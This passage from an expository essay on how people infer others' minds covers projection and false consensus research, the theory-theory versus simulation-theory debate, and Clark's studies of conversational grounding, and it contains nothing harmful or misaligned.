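| D | 30% | dislikes | 20% | −10 | 40% | +10 |

Both sets of estimates follow her tastes perfectly. With the bolder set, she projects too much. She mostly overestimates the actors she likes and underestimates the one she dislikes, and the correlation between her tastes and her errors is .66. With the milder set, the correlation is −.17, so she projects slightly too little.

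The first experiment applied this measure to 122 undergraduates at Brown University. The students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated what percentage of people would agree with each. Krueger and Clement took the true percentages from the inventory's manual, which reports results from a national sample.

On average, a student's own answers correlated .35 with her estimates. They correlated .18 with the true percentages, so some projection was justified. But they also correlated .16 with her errors, and Krueger and Clement call this correlation the truly false consensus effect. If the students had projected only as much as their answers warranted, the correlation with errors would have been about zero.

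Given the spread of the true percentages and of the estimates, these correlations imply that the statements a typical student agreed with were about 6 percentage points more popular than the others, but that she estimated them to be about 14 points more popular. That gap was too large, even though Dawes's uniform prior allows 33 points. Krueger and Clement had left out statements that nearly everybody accepts or rejects, so the true percentages lay closer together than a uniform prior assumes. A student at Brown is also an imperfect sample of American adults.

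Even so, the students would have done worse without projecting. Their estimates correlated only .07 with the true percentages, and when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to .01. Students whose answers closely matched the national sample did not project more than the others, though they had good reason to.

Krueger and Clement tried to reduce the excess with warnings and feedback. They warned some students that people who agree with a statement usually overestimate how many others agree, showed others the true percentage after every estimate, and did both with a third group. None of these treatments significantly reduced projection or its excess. Feedback cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19 because students learned to make less extreme estimates, but their errors still leaned towards their own answers.

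If people treated themselves as one randomly drawn case, as Dawes's argument recommends, they would give another randomly drawn person's answer the same weight as their own. In a second experiment, 97 students considered the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and learned how another student, supposedly chosen at random, had answered. Their own agreement raised their final estimates of how common agreement was by 21 points, while learning that the other student agreed raised them by less than 10. They expected the other student to project, however, and guessed the size of that effect almost exactly.

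In the last experiment, Krueger and Clement described the Stanford sandwich board study to 222 students and asked how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then asked the students to imagine that they had met one participant, then three, and then about twenty, all of whom had agreed. Another 97 students estimated the share of blue chips in an urn after imaginary draws of one, three and twenty blue chips.

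After twenty observations, the formula gives 95 per cent. The students with the urn estimated 84 per cent. Among those judging the sandwich-board study, students who would have worn the sign themselves estimated 67 per cent, and those who would have refused estimated 52. The gap between them had narrowed from 20 points to 15, which was not a statistically significant change. By then a student's own choice should have made a difference of less than 5 points.

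The urn results also cast doubt on Dawes's account of how people reason when they project. After one blue chip, three quarters of the students left their estimate at 50 per cent, although the formula gives 67. People who infer so little from one chip probably don't estimate what others are like by treating themselves as a sample of one. Krueger and Clement conclude that projection is closer to an automatic association, "most people are like me", which sometimes gives the statistically correct answer by accident.

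The sandwich-board result is less conclusive than it looks, because the students may not have believed that twenty people who all agreed were a random sample, and students who distrusted the sample had reason to keep relying on their own responses. This doubt applies less to the second experiment, where a computer appeared to pick the other student from a database, or to the feedback, which gave true percentages. Together, the experiments make a good case that people give their own responses too much weight. *A Replication Of Stern, West, And Schmitt (2014) Indicates Less False Consensus* (2021), a preregistered replication with 1,005 participants, also found a truly false consensus effect among American liberals, moderates and conservatives, who all overestimated agreement within their own group.

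### From a group to one person

Projection is therefore partly justified in judgments about groups, though usually somewhat excessive. But a host deciding whether to shut the window for one guest needs to know what she wants, not what percentage of people would want it shut. That percentage gives him only a prior, and he can get further evidence from the guest herself.

An excess of the usual size matters little when the evidence is as good as the guest's cardigan. If two hosts started with estimates of 66 and 49 per cent, as far apart as the two groups in the four stories, the cardigan would raise their estimates to 94 and 88 per cent. The gap matters more when her ambiguous question is their only evidence.

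A person can also judge an individual correctly while being wrong about people in general. Students who had refused the sandwich board thought that a student who wore it must have an unusual personality. In the same way, a host who likes cold rooms may see his guest shiver, decide that she gets cold easily, and shut the window. He has read her correctly, even if he still believes that most guests like cold rooms as much as he does. Estimates of percentages cannot show how quickly people make such exceptions as they learn one person's preferences.

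People can project their own opinions onto someone even when they know what that person chose. Orhun and Urminsky's *Conditional Projection* gives the example of a woman who knows, during a presidential election, that her colleague supports John McCain. She can conclude that he prefers McCain to Barack Obama, but not how much he likes or dislikes Obama, and her own opinion of Obama may influence her guess.

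## Theory or simulation: the dispute from 1978 to 2006

The woman who guesses how much her colleague dislikes Obama may imagine being a McCain supporter and notice how she then feels about Obama. Or she may reason that people who back one candidate usually dislike the other, and let her own opinion influence the estimate. The false-consensus experiments compared people's guesses with their own preferences, so they could not show how people arrived at the guesses. Philosophers and psychologists began arguing about that process in the late 1970s, and for many years most of them treated the question as a choice between two theories.

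### The false-belief task

Psychologists' usual name for mindreading, "theory of mind", comes from a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They showed Sarah, an adult chimpanzee, short films of a man with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of his reach, and stopped each film before he solved it. Sarah then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. In the first series she picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and they concluded that she understood what the man was trying to do.

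But she might have picked what she would have done herself, or what she wanted to see happen. She tended to pick a good outcome when the man in the film was a trainer she liked and a mishap when he was one she disliked. Her choices are therefore uncertain evidence of what she thought he wanted.

Philosophers who commented on the paper suggested a stricter test. If a man knows where the bananas are, anyone else who knows can predict where he will go without thinking about his mind. An observer needs to consider the man's beliefs only when they are false.

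Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into an experiment in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. Maxi comes back for his chocolate, and the child hearing the story has to point to where Maxi will look. Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two stories of this kind. None of the children between three and four got both right, compared with 57 per cent of those between four and six and 86 per cent of those between six and nine. Children who answered wrongly typically pointed to the green cupboard, where they knew the chocolate was.

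Here the younger children seem to project their knowledge but not their wants. The philosophers Stich and Nichols (1992) point out in *Folk Psychology* that these children did not want Maxi's chocolate, or want to keep it from his greedy brother, as Maxi does in part of the story. The children predicted what someone with Maxi's wishes and their own knowledge would do. So children seem able to allow for a want they don't share before they can do the same for a belief.

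Much younger children may be sensitive to false beliefs when a test doesn't require them to answer questions. In a 2005 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon let 15-month-old infants watch an actor hide a toy, which then moved to another box. The infants looked longer when the actor reached for a box that didn't match her belief about the toy's location, even when that belief was false. Several laboratories have since failed to replicate results of this kind, and psychologists still disagree about whether infants who look longer are thinking about beliefs.

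### Theory theory

Theory theorists held that the older children could predict Maxi's search because they knew more about how minds work in general. Stich and Nichols, in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, define this knowledge as a body of information, some of it possibly wrong, about psychological processes and how they lead to behavior. Most of it is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it, much as they follow rules of grammar they could not write down.

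Philosophers have tried to write down some of the laws. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the law of sight, is roughly that a person with working eyes who faces an object in good light will normally see it. Another is that if someone wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about, she will, other things being equal, decide to take that action.

"Other things being equal" stands in for many unstated conditions. An earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a fuller law for predicting what someone will do after losing a credit card. In plain words, she will probably act if she believes that something bad will follow from the loss unless she acts, doesn't want that to happen, and doesn't expect acting to cause anything she would mind more than the loss itself. Even this law ends with an "etc." and another "other things being equal".

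Theory theorists disagree about where such knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that children build it as scientists build theories, by collecting evidence, proposing explanations and revising them when they fail. On this view, a three-year-old who points to the green cupboard has an unfinished theory of mind. Alan Leslie and other nativists hold that the core of the knowledge is inborn. It belongs to a module, a specialised part of the mind that matures as the child grows, and children learn the rest from experience.

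Goldman, a critic of both forms, raises a difficulty that mainly affects the first. Scientists who look at similar evidence often end up with different theories, whereas children all seem to arrive at the same one. Stich and Nichols answer that children in the same community also arrive at much the same grammar, although each hears different sentences. They think natural selection has probably helped by providing either inborn knowledge or a special way of learning.

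### Simulation theory

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed an alternative in 1986, and Alvin Goldman defended a version of it in 1989. Stich and Nichols, who oppose it, explain it by comparison with testing an aeroplane. An engineer can predict how a new plane will behave by calculating from aerodynamic theory, or by putting a model in a wind tunnel and watching it. If she only imagines the model in the tunnel, she has nothing to watch and must rely on what she knows about planes. But someone who wants to predict what another person will do already has a working human mind, their own, to use as the model.

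Goldman's procedure, applied to a host who notices that his guest is sitting by an open window, goes like this:

1. The host forms pretend beliefs and desires to match hers. He pretends that he is in her chair with a draught on his neck and that he would like to be comfortable.
2. He feeds these into his own decision-making process, which normally takes his real beliefs and desires and produces real choices.
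3. He runs the process offline, disconnected from the systems that would carry out its decisions. It produces a decision to ask for the window to be shut, but he doesn't open his mouth.
4. He attributes the result to her and expects her to ask.

If his decision-making works like hers and the inputs are close enough, his output will usually be close to hers, so he doesn't need a law about how wants lead to actions.

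This procedure starts from what the guest wants and ends with what she will do. To work out what somebody wants, a mindreader has to run it in reverse. Stich and Nichols give the example of a stranger in a restaurant who comes up to your table and speaks to you in a foreign language. You look for pretend beliefs and desires that would have led you to do the same. He may have a question and think you speak only that language. He may want to impress you, or to make you laugh. If you know he is humourless, you can rule out the last. But usually several possibilities remain, and you don't know enough about him to choose between them.

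Gordon, Heal and Goldman disagreed about what happens inside a simulation. In the version Goldman published in 2006, the simulator has to recognise by introspection that his pretend state is a decision or a desire before he can attribute it to the other person, so he must already have the concept of a desire. Gordon thought that simulation required no introspection and, in most cases, no such concept. His simulator looks at the world from the other person's role, as an actor does who has fully taken on a part. To find out whether the other person believes that the window is open, he just asks himself, in that role, whether the window is open. Peter Carruthers objected that even if this works for beliefs, it is hard to see how it would work for goals. The simulator can look at the window to see whether it is open, but he has nothing comparable to look at when the question is what the other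 person wants.

Heal disagreed with both about what kind of claim simulation theory was. Goldman regarded it as an ordinary scientific hypothesis that experiments could refute. Heal thought we could know, without experiments, that simulation plays a substantial part in understanding other people's thoughts.

### Where the mindreader's own values enter

Gordon described simulation as the ability to make decisions based on facts and values, combined with the ability to substitute pretend facts and values for one's own. A mindreader who doesn't make the substitution uses his own values by default.

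Goldman allowed the mindreader to assume, until he learns otherwise, that another person has "the same basic likings that I have: for food, love, warmth, and so on". Gordon proposed a "principle of least pretending", by which people depart from their own view of the world only when something in the other person's behavior doesn't fit it. In the restaurant example, you would choose the explanation that requires the least pretending. Both proposals start from projection, which would give a host his prior when he knows little about his guest.

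Simulating another person's decision takes more work when their values differ from the mindreader's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone predicting how an acquaintance will vote. He thinks candidate A is obviously better, but then he recalls things she has said, how she dresses and what she eats, and tries to adopt the outlook behind these habits, as an actor would. From that outlook, candidate B may seem the natural choice. Meanwhile, he has to keep his own political preferences from influencing the pretend decision, which simulation theorists call quarantining them.

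His values may also affect his prediction through the decision process. Suppose the host knows that his guest would like to be warm but would hate to be a nuisance. To predict whether she will ask about the window, he has to weigh one wish against the other, and he will presumably weigh them as he would for himself unless he has a reason to do otherwise.

Simulating a value therefore takes more than representing it, but doesn't require holding it. A host who doesn't care about sleeping children would have to pretend to himself that he does, for long enough to work out what follows from caring. So even if mindreading is simulation, his indifference is a handicap only if he finds it hard to pretend.

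### The first round of arguments

The simulation theorists' early arguments were mostly objections to theory theory. They said that nobody had stated the theory's supposed laws without making them vague or false, and that four-year-olds seemed too young to have mastered anything so complicated. Stich and Nichols answered both objections by comparing the theory to grammar. Linguists have not written a complete grammar of any language, and children learn to speak even earlier, yet nobody concludes that speakers know no grammar. The reply works, but it shows only that people *could* have such a theory of minds.

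Gordon also argued that simulation is simpler. A person needs a decision-making process anyway, so a separate store of laws describing it would be unnecessary. But to simulate others, a child must also develop the ability to feed pretend inputs into the process and to stop its output from turning into action, and neither ability helps her make her own everyday decisions. Simplicity therefore doesn't clearly favor either side.

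Autism seemed to offer better evidence. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith gave a version of the false-belief task to 20 autistic children, and 16 failed. Nearly all of a group of children with Down's syndrome passed, although their IQs were substantially lower. Autistic children also engage in much less pretend play, and Gordon pointed out that simulation would explain both facts, because it consists of pretending. Leslie explained them equally well by proposing that autistic children have difficulty thinking about mental states. A child has to do this to understand that her mother is pretending a banana is a telephone, and also to understand that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. Neither explanation easily accounts for the four autistic children who passed, unless they could also pretend, and the study did not report whether they could. Ordinary children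 are a further problem for simulation theorists, because they pretend by the age of two and a half but fail the false-belief task for another year or more.

### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols thought mistakes in predicting other people would be more revealing than successes. Suppose human decision-making has a quirk that hardly anybody knows about. Someone who predicts others by theory will miss the quirk because it isn't in her theory, but someone who simulates them should predict it, because her own decision-making has the same quirk and will show it when run offline. So if people mispredict choices they would make themselves, they are probably not simulating.

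Their best-known example comes from a lottery experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1975. Office workers bought one-dollar tickets for a football lottery. Some chose their ticket and others received one. Before the draw, each named a price for selling it. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. The difference surprises most people who hear about the experiment, and simulation theorists have to explain why people don't predict it by imagining themselves in each situation.

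One explanation is that they imagine the wrong situation. A one-sentence description leaves out the office, the seller, the look of the tickets and the wait before the offer. Even a good decision-making process will produce a poor prediction if the scene fed into it is incomplete.

Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, designed an experiment to meet this objection. They repeated Langer's study with American participants and found an effect of choosing. Other participants then watched a videotape of the whole procedure, from when the tickets were handed out to the offer to buy one back. These observers received the same answer sheet as the person on the tape and predicted the price that person would write down, but they did not predict the effect.

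Perner, of the Maxi experiment, and Anton Kühberger tried with two colleagues to reproduce Langer's result and largely failed. They suggested that the effect might not exist, or might depend on a delicate mix of circumstances, such as how much the seller talks to the buyer, which the tape may not have captured or the observers may have missed. Nichols and colleagues replied that whatever caused the effect in their own study was visible to the observers on the tape. They added that people routinely use very subtle cues to tell whether a driver will let them merge or whether someone wants to end a conversation. If simulation needs better information than a full videotape, it can't account for much of everyday mindreading.

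That is a fair point about everyday life, but their experiment was less secure than they suggested. All the observers in each condition watched the same tape. Selling prices varied widely, so the seller on a tape may not have been typical. Nichols and colleagues drew the observers at random from the same pool as the sellers, but that doesn't solve this problem.

A study by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, which Nichols and colleagues also cite, avoids the problem because people predicted their own choices. People usually want more money to part with an object they own than they would have given up to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Loewenstein and Adler let a university class examine a mug with the school's logo. About half the students imagined owning the mug and marked whether they would keep it or trade it for sums from 25 cents to $10. Then everyone received a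 mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, students had predicted they would trade it for $3.73 on average, but they actually wanted $5.40. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

Here the predictor and the person predicted were the same student, a minute or so apart. The pretend input was also about as simple as possible, since the students had the mug in front of them and only had to imagine owning it. A simulation theorist can say that imagining ownership doesn't change feelings the way owning something does. This may well be true, but it limits what simulation can do. If I can't tell how much I would want the mug once I had it, I can't use my own reaction to work out how much you want yours.

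Heal accepted that simulation does not cover these cases and restricted it to thoughts that are connected by reasons. If I know that you want sushi and think you can get it by calling a certain restaurant, I can take on the same want and belief and see that calling makes sense. If I know only that you have taken a drug, I can't work out its effects by thinking your thoughts, because the drug does not act by giving you reasons. I need information about the drug. Choosing a lottery ticket does not improve its odds, so the effect of choosing on the price is more like the effect of the drug. The same goes for a 1977 experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology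 as a Theory*, Nisbett and Wilson found that people mispredict their own behavior in the same circumstances where they give contrived explanations of it.

The restriction saves simulation theory from most of the argument from error, but it also limits what the theory can explain about wishes. A host who knows that his guest is cold can work out that she wants the window shut, and that she would be glad of a blanket if the window sticks. He can't work out that she is cold in the same way, because she didn't reason her way to being cold. On Heal's account, simulation explains how people infer one want from another, but they must identify basic likings through observation, general knowledge, or the assumption that others are like themselves.

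### Mistakes that lead away from the self

Other errors are harder to attribute to thin descriptions or odd causes. Wimmer and colleagues (1988), whose work Stich and Nichols discuss at length, sat two children on opposite sides of a table with a closed box between them. One child watched as the other either looked inside or heard from an adult, in a whisper, what was in it. Most three-year-olds and some four-year-olds then said that the other child did not know what was in the box. They almost never made this mistake about themselves. In a further test, they agreed that the other child had looked but still often denied that she knew.

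Slightly older children, aged four, made a similar mistake about inference. A child and another person both saw that a container held only chocolate nuts. One of them then learned, without seeing it happen, that a single sweet had gone from the container into a bag. When the children learned this, they worked out what was in the bag. When the other person learned it, most of the children said that he didn't know what was in the bag.

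These children would have done better by projecting, because they learned things by looking, listening and inferring but did not expect others to do the same. Theory theorists can say that the children had not yet learned how people come to know things. The error is harder for simulation theorists to explain, because the children's own minds did not work the way they thought the other child's did. Still, a child might be able to simulate a decision before being able to simulate how someone forms a belief.

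A simpler test, using a box of Smarties, supports the same point. Children saw the box, said that it contained Smarties, and then found a pencil inside instead. Most of the younger ones wrongly predicted what a friend who had not looked inside would think. Yet more than half of those who got this wrong could remember that they themselves had thought there were Smarties in the box a few minutes earlier. They did not use the memory of their own mistake to predict their friend's.

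Rebecca Saxe renewed the argument in *Against Simulation* (2005), claiming that the errors of both children and adults look like the products of a mistaken theory. A study of married couples by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) provides an example in adults. Husbands and wives expected their partners to claim too much credit for the good things in the marriage and too little responsibility for the bad, but people tended to claim more than their share of both. A wife would have predicted her husband's answers better by consulting her own than by relying on the idea that people flatter themselves.

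### When one's own states leak in

In many errors, people do attribute to others what they themselves would think or want, and Goldman (2006) centred his reply on these errors. Quarantining takes effort and sometimes fails, letting the mindreader's own beliefs and desires into the simulation. A simulation theorist should therefore expect such errors. For example, people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Three-year-olds who send Maxi to the green cupboard could be making the same kind of mistake.

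But a theory can also contain a rule that produces self-centred errors. Stich and Nichols suggest that a young child may have learned how beliefs and wants lead to actions without having learned much about where beliefs come from. She might then assume that everyone believes whatever is true. Because she takes her own beliefs to be true, she would attribute them to Maxi without simulating anything.

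This rule makes good sense for beliefs, which are supposed to match the world, but less sense for wants. The host who finds the room stuffy can reason that his guest will have noticed that the window is better open only if he mistakes his own taste for a fact about the room. Leakage of preferences is therefore slightly better evidence for simulation than leakage of knowledge. But Krueger and Clement's association, "most people are like me", would also produce leakage of preferences, and it is closer to a crude theory than to imagination.

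Errors in one direction thus fit both views, while errors in the other direction mainly fit theory theory. This supports theory theory less than it seems to, because a theory can contain any mistake. Stich and Nichols admit that their view didn't allow anyone to predict the order in which children would learn the principles. When a new error is found, a theory theorist can add a false belief to the theory, and a simulation theorist can adjust the pretend inputs.

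### Hybrids

By the early 2000s, most participants in the dispute accepted that people use both theory and simulation. Paul Harris gave the most convincing example of simulation. He pointed out that English speakers can predict very accurately which sentences other English speakers will find ungrammatical. They surely do this by checking how a sentence sounds to them, not by applying a theory of how other people judge sentences.

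Nichols and Stich accepted this kind of argument in *Mindreading* (2003), and used accuracy as one guide to whether people simulate or rely on information about minds. They inferred simulation where people predict very accurately with little apparent knowledge to draw on, as when predicting what someone will conclude from her beliefs. They inferred that people rely on incomplete information where mistakes are large and systematic, as with the mug. Goldman's *Simulating Minds* (2006) gave simulation the larger role but also kept a role for theory, for instance in suggesting which wants to try out when someone's behavior is puzzling.

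| Task | Nichols and Stich | Goldman |
|---|---|---|
| What someone wants | Information about people, applied to what she says and does | Trying out pretend wants, often starting from one's own |
| What someone believes | One's own beliefs by default, corrected by information about what she has seen and heard | Pretend beliefs in place of one's own |
| What she will conclude from her beliefs | One's own reasoning | One's own reasoning |
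| How she will pursue a goal | One's own ability to plan, with some added information | One's own decision-making process |

The two hybrid theories agree on much of this, but they disagree most sharply about how people work out what others want. Nichols and Stich think a person collects evidence about what others want, then uses his own mind to predict what they will do about it. Goldman thinks the person's own preferences already affect his judgment of what others want. The mug findings suggest that relying on oneself is a poor way to get an accurate answer, but people may do it anyway.

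Goldman treated recognising emotions in faces as a simpler and more automatic kind of simulation, which he and others linked to mirror neurons, cells that respond both to one's own actions and to the same actions in others. Some evidence on whether understanding a feeling requires having it comes from Huntington's disease, which damages the ability to feel disgust. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people with the disease have difficulty recognising disgust in a face, although they still know what disgust is and can see well enough. They can still judge that someone is disgusted from other things they see. Luca Barlassina (2013) concluded that people recognise disgust partly by simulation and partly by theory. People who lose the feeling evidently lose one way of recognising it in others but keep another, though a basic reaction such as disgust may be a poor guide to how people understand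 something like caring about a sleeping child.

### Whether the two views can be told apart

Daniel Dennett had argued in 1987 that simulation depended on theory. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on what I know about bridges. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that you, unlike a bridge, are like me, so I can let my own mind run instead of working out from a theory what yours will do.

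Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that to simulate you I must assume that you are like me, and a general assumption that people are alike is a piece of theory. One reply is that the likeness only has to exist, and I don't have to know about it, just as salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows the chemistry. This seems right about how a simulation succeeds, but less so about when to trust one. A host deciding whether his guest feels the cold as he does has to consider how alike they are, and the more he adjusts for their differences, the more he needs to know about her.

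Jerry Fodor thought that people make their own decisions by applying an internal theory of decision-making. If so, someone who runs that process offline to predict a friend's decision is both simulating and using a theory. Stich and Nichols agreed to count this as support for the simulation account, which kept the dispute going but made it partly about where in the mind the theory is stored.

Everyday cases are just as mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a boy called Jimmy who is happy whenever he finds a dollar. People can conclude that he is happy after finding one without simulating him. But they also recognise at once that in some situations finding a dollar would not cheer him up, and they have surely not memorised a list of these. They may notice the exceptions by briefly imagining themselves in his place, using simulation to check what looks like the application of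 a rule.

By 1997, Stich and Nichols no longer thought it useful to ask which theory was right. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, they argued that so many different processes were called "simulation" that the term no longer picked out anything worth having a theory about, and they proposed a finer classification. In a 2005 reply to Saxe, Jason Mitchell called the choice between the two theories a false dichotomy. Many writers now prefer to ask how much stored information about people a given act of mindreading requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2017 entry reports a consensus that both theorising and simulation are important, but describes the evidence as too weak to establish how much each contributes.

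## Grounding and self-centred errors in conversation, 1986–2021

In most of the experiments on theory and simulation, people had to judge someone they could not question. The children could not ask Maxi where he thought the chocolate was, and the people who watched the lottery tape could not ask the seller to name a price. In conversation people can ask, and in the 1980s Herbert Clark and his colleagues began to study how they use that opportunity. Clark had already described what Ann needs to know before she can mention the film at the Roxy. He now studied how she and Bob make sure that Bob is thinking of the right film.

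Clark and Schaefer (1989) argue in *Contributing to Discourse* that most theories of conversation left this step out. In Stalnaker's model, an assertion becomes common ground unless there is some sign of trouble. But suppose Ann says "She's leaving" and means that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may mishear this as "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. In each case he has no reason to object, so he and Ann add different things to what they take to be shared, and their later remarks may widen the misunderstanding.

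People guard against this by grounding, the work partners do in conversation to establish that they have understood what was said well enough for the purpose at hand. In a recorded British conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, one man asks another how much Norman gets off. The second man says "pardon", hears the question again and replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday". His reply answers the question and shows that he understood it. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known that he had misunderstood the question.

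Clark and Schaefer conclude that asking a question, like shaking hands, takes two people. Ann can't shake hands with an unconscious man, even if she pumps his hand.

### Twelve figures and a screen

The best-known evidence comes from *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Pairs of Stanford students sat at tables separated by an opaque screen. Each student had the same twelve tangram figures, black geometric shapes that vaguely resemble people and other things. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the matching set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times with the same figures, in a new order each time, and misplaced only 2 per cent of the figures.

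In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round he was calling it "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the average number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

The matchers helped produce these descriptions. In the first round, the director gave a description and the matcher simply accepted it for only 18 per cent of the figures. By the last round, this happened for 84 per cent. Otherwise one of them usually amended the description or checked it, often in one of these ways:

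| Move | Example | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The matcher signals that she needs more | "Putting a shoe on?" | 36% | 3% |
| The matcher adds a detail for the director to confirm | "Kind of standing up?" | 37% | 2% |
| The matcher offers a different description | "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" | 10% | 0% |
| The director checks after she has accepted | "You've got that one, right?" | 35% | 5% |

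The percentages give the share of figures for which the pair made each move, and a pair could make several moves for one figure.

A simpler explanation for the shorter descriptions is that directors said only enough to distinguish a figure from those still on the table. This would explain why descriptions became shorter within a round, as fewer figures remained. In the first round, they lost 4.6 words with each successive position. If elimination were the only cause, they should have shortened just as much in the sixth round, but they lost only 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs infer that by then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had agreed on earlier. The comparison is less decisive than it seems, because the eight-word descriptions of the sixth round were too short to lose 4.6 words at every position.

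A 1966 experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer gives stronger evidence that the listener's replies matter (described in Clark and Bangerter's *Changing Ideas about Reference*, 2004). Some participants described abstract figures to a partner who could answer "uh-huh" or "which one?" Over repeated rounds, their descriptions shrank from about ten words to two. Others described the same figures to a tape recorder for a future listener, and their descriptions did not get shorter. The groups had equal practice, so practice alone cannot explain the difference.

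The tangram pairs needed so much discussion because they had no established names for the figures. When Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs ran a pilot study with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" at first mention. Those students could rely on what all English speakers know, whereas the tangram pairs had to create common ground during the task.

Clark and Bangerter report that people who had needed to say "the dress shoe" to distinguish one shoe from two others mostly kept saying it when that was the only shoe left. They tended to drop the extra word when they got a new partner. So the longer name seems to have reflected an agreement with a particular person as well as a habit.

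The partners didn't always have to see a figure in the same way. One pair never agreed on what a certain figure looked like, so the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun". Each could use the other's description without adopting it. Likewise, a host who finds a closed window stuffy can learn that his guest finds it cosy, and they can then talk about the window without difficulty.

### Why overhearers understand less

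In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, Michael Schober and Clark (1989) found evidence that understanding depends on more than hearing the words and having the right background. A director and a matcher arranged tangram figures while other people listened and tried to arrange the same figures. The overhearers heard every word but placed fewer figures correctly than the matchers did. The director and matcher had started as strangers, so they had no private history that the overhearers lacked.

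In Schober and Clark's explanation, a matcher who was lost could say so, and the director would then add a detail or try another description. Once the matcher had the right figure, they both moved on, whether or not an overhearer had found it. Overhearers may also have tried less hard because nobody was relying on them, which could account for part of the gap.

Other people's repairs can still help an overhearer. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* reports work by Jean Fox Tree in which people who overheard two partners discussing abstract shapes understood more than people who overheard one person describing them. The advantage appears to come from hearing the shapes described from several points of view, since a listener who doesn't understand one description may understand another.

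### Good enough for the purpose

Understanding is never perfect, so partners need some standard for when to stop checking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this the grounding criterion. The speaker and the listener must mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes. Each contribution to a conversation has two phases:

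1. In the presentation phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider.
2. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence that she believes she has understood it. If she hasn't, they work on it until she can.

Her evidence can be a nod or an "uh huh", a suitable next remark, or unbroken attention. Clark and Brennan argue that a suitable next remark both accepts the previous one and carries the conversation forward, and that attention needs no separate acknowledgment. Replies therefore don't have to form an endless series, like the one that troubled the philosophers, in which each reply needs another to show that it was understood.

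How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. When British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it word for word more than 70 per cent of the time. A friend telling a story is content with a nod. Two people in the same conversation may also have different standards. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who teaches his five-year-old son a game and keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood.

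People also try to minimize their joint effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the principle of least collaborative effort. Speakers often start with a description they know is inadequate, such as "what's-his-name", and let the listener help. A speaker who wanted to save only her own effort, while still being understood, would instead look for the shortest sufficient description and say it once. But a rough description and a quick question can take less joint effort than a perfect description that the speaker spends half a minute composing.

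This makes the guest's request, "Could you do something about that window?", seem less careless. She can leave the details open partly because her host can ask what she means. If she had written the same sentence in a note, he would have had to guess.

Clark and Brennan use such differences to explain how the medium affects grounding. They list eleven costs to the speaker, the listener or both, including those of planning a remark, producing it, understanding it, changing speakers and repairing mistakes. When a medium makes one technique harder to use, people tend to switch to another.

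| Medium | What the partners can do | How they can repair a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | See and hear each other in the same surroundings, without delay | A puzzled look may be enough |
| Telephone | Hear each other without delay | One of them has to speak, but "pardon?" will do |
| Typing between terminals | Receive messages almost at once and look back over recent ones | A quick "okay" is hard to time and may interrupt |
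| Email or letter | Revise before sending and reread after receiving | They need another message, and the recipient may already have acted |

Writers take more trouble over a letter than speakers do over a remark, because writers have time to revise and cannot see the reader's reaction.

Clark and Krych (2004) measured how much worse people work together when they cannot watch or question each other. Directors told builders how to assemble Lego models. Pairs were much slower when the director could not see the builder's workspace, and builders made many more errors when they had only recorded instructions. When the director could see the workspace, builders often held a block over a possible position and waited, and directors changed their instructions mid-sentence. A builder who does this needs only a reasonable guess about where the director wants the block, because she can correct him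 before he presses it down.

### The candle the speaker could not see

In Clark's account, speakers choose words that will be clear given their common ground with listeners, and listeners use the same common ground to interpret those words. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), Boaz Keysar and colleagues questioned whether listeners limit themselves to common ground.

The experimenters placed an upright grid of sixteen compartments between a listener and a director, who was working for them and followed a script. The listener could see into every compartment, but some had backs that blocked the director's view. In one arrangement the grid held three candles of different sizes, with the smallest in a blocked compartment. When the director asked for "the small candle", he must have meant the medium-sized one, since it was the smaller of the two he could see.

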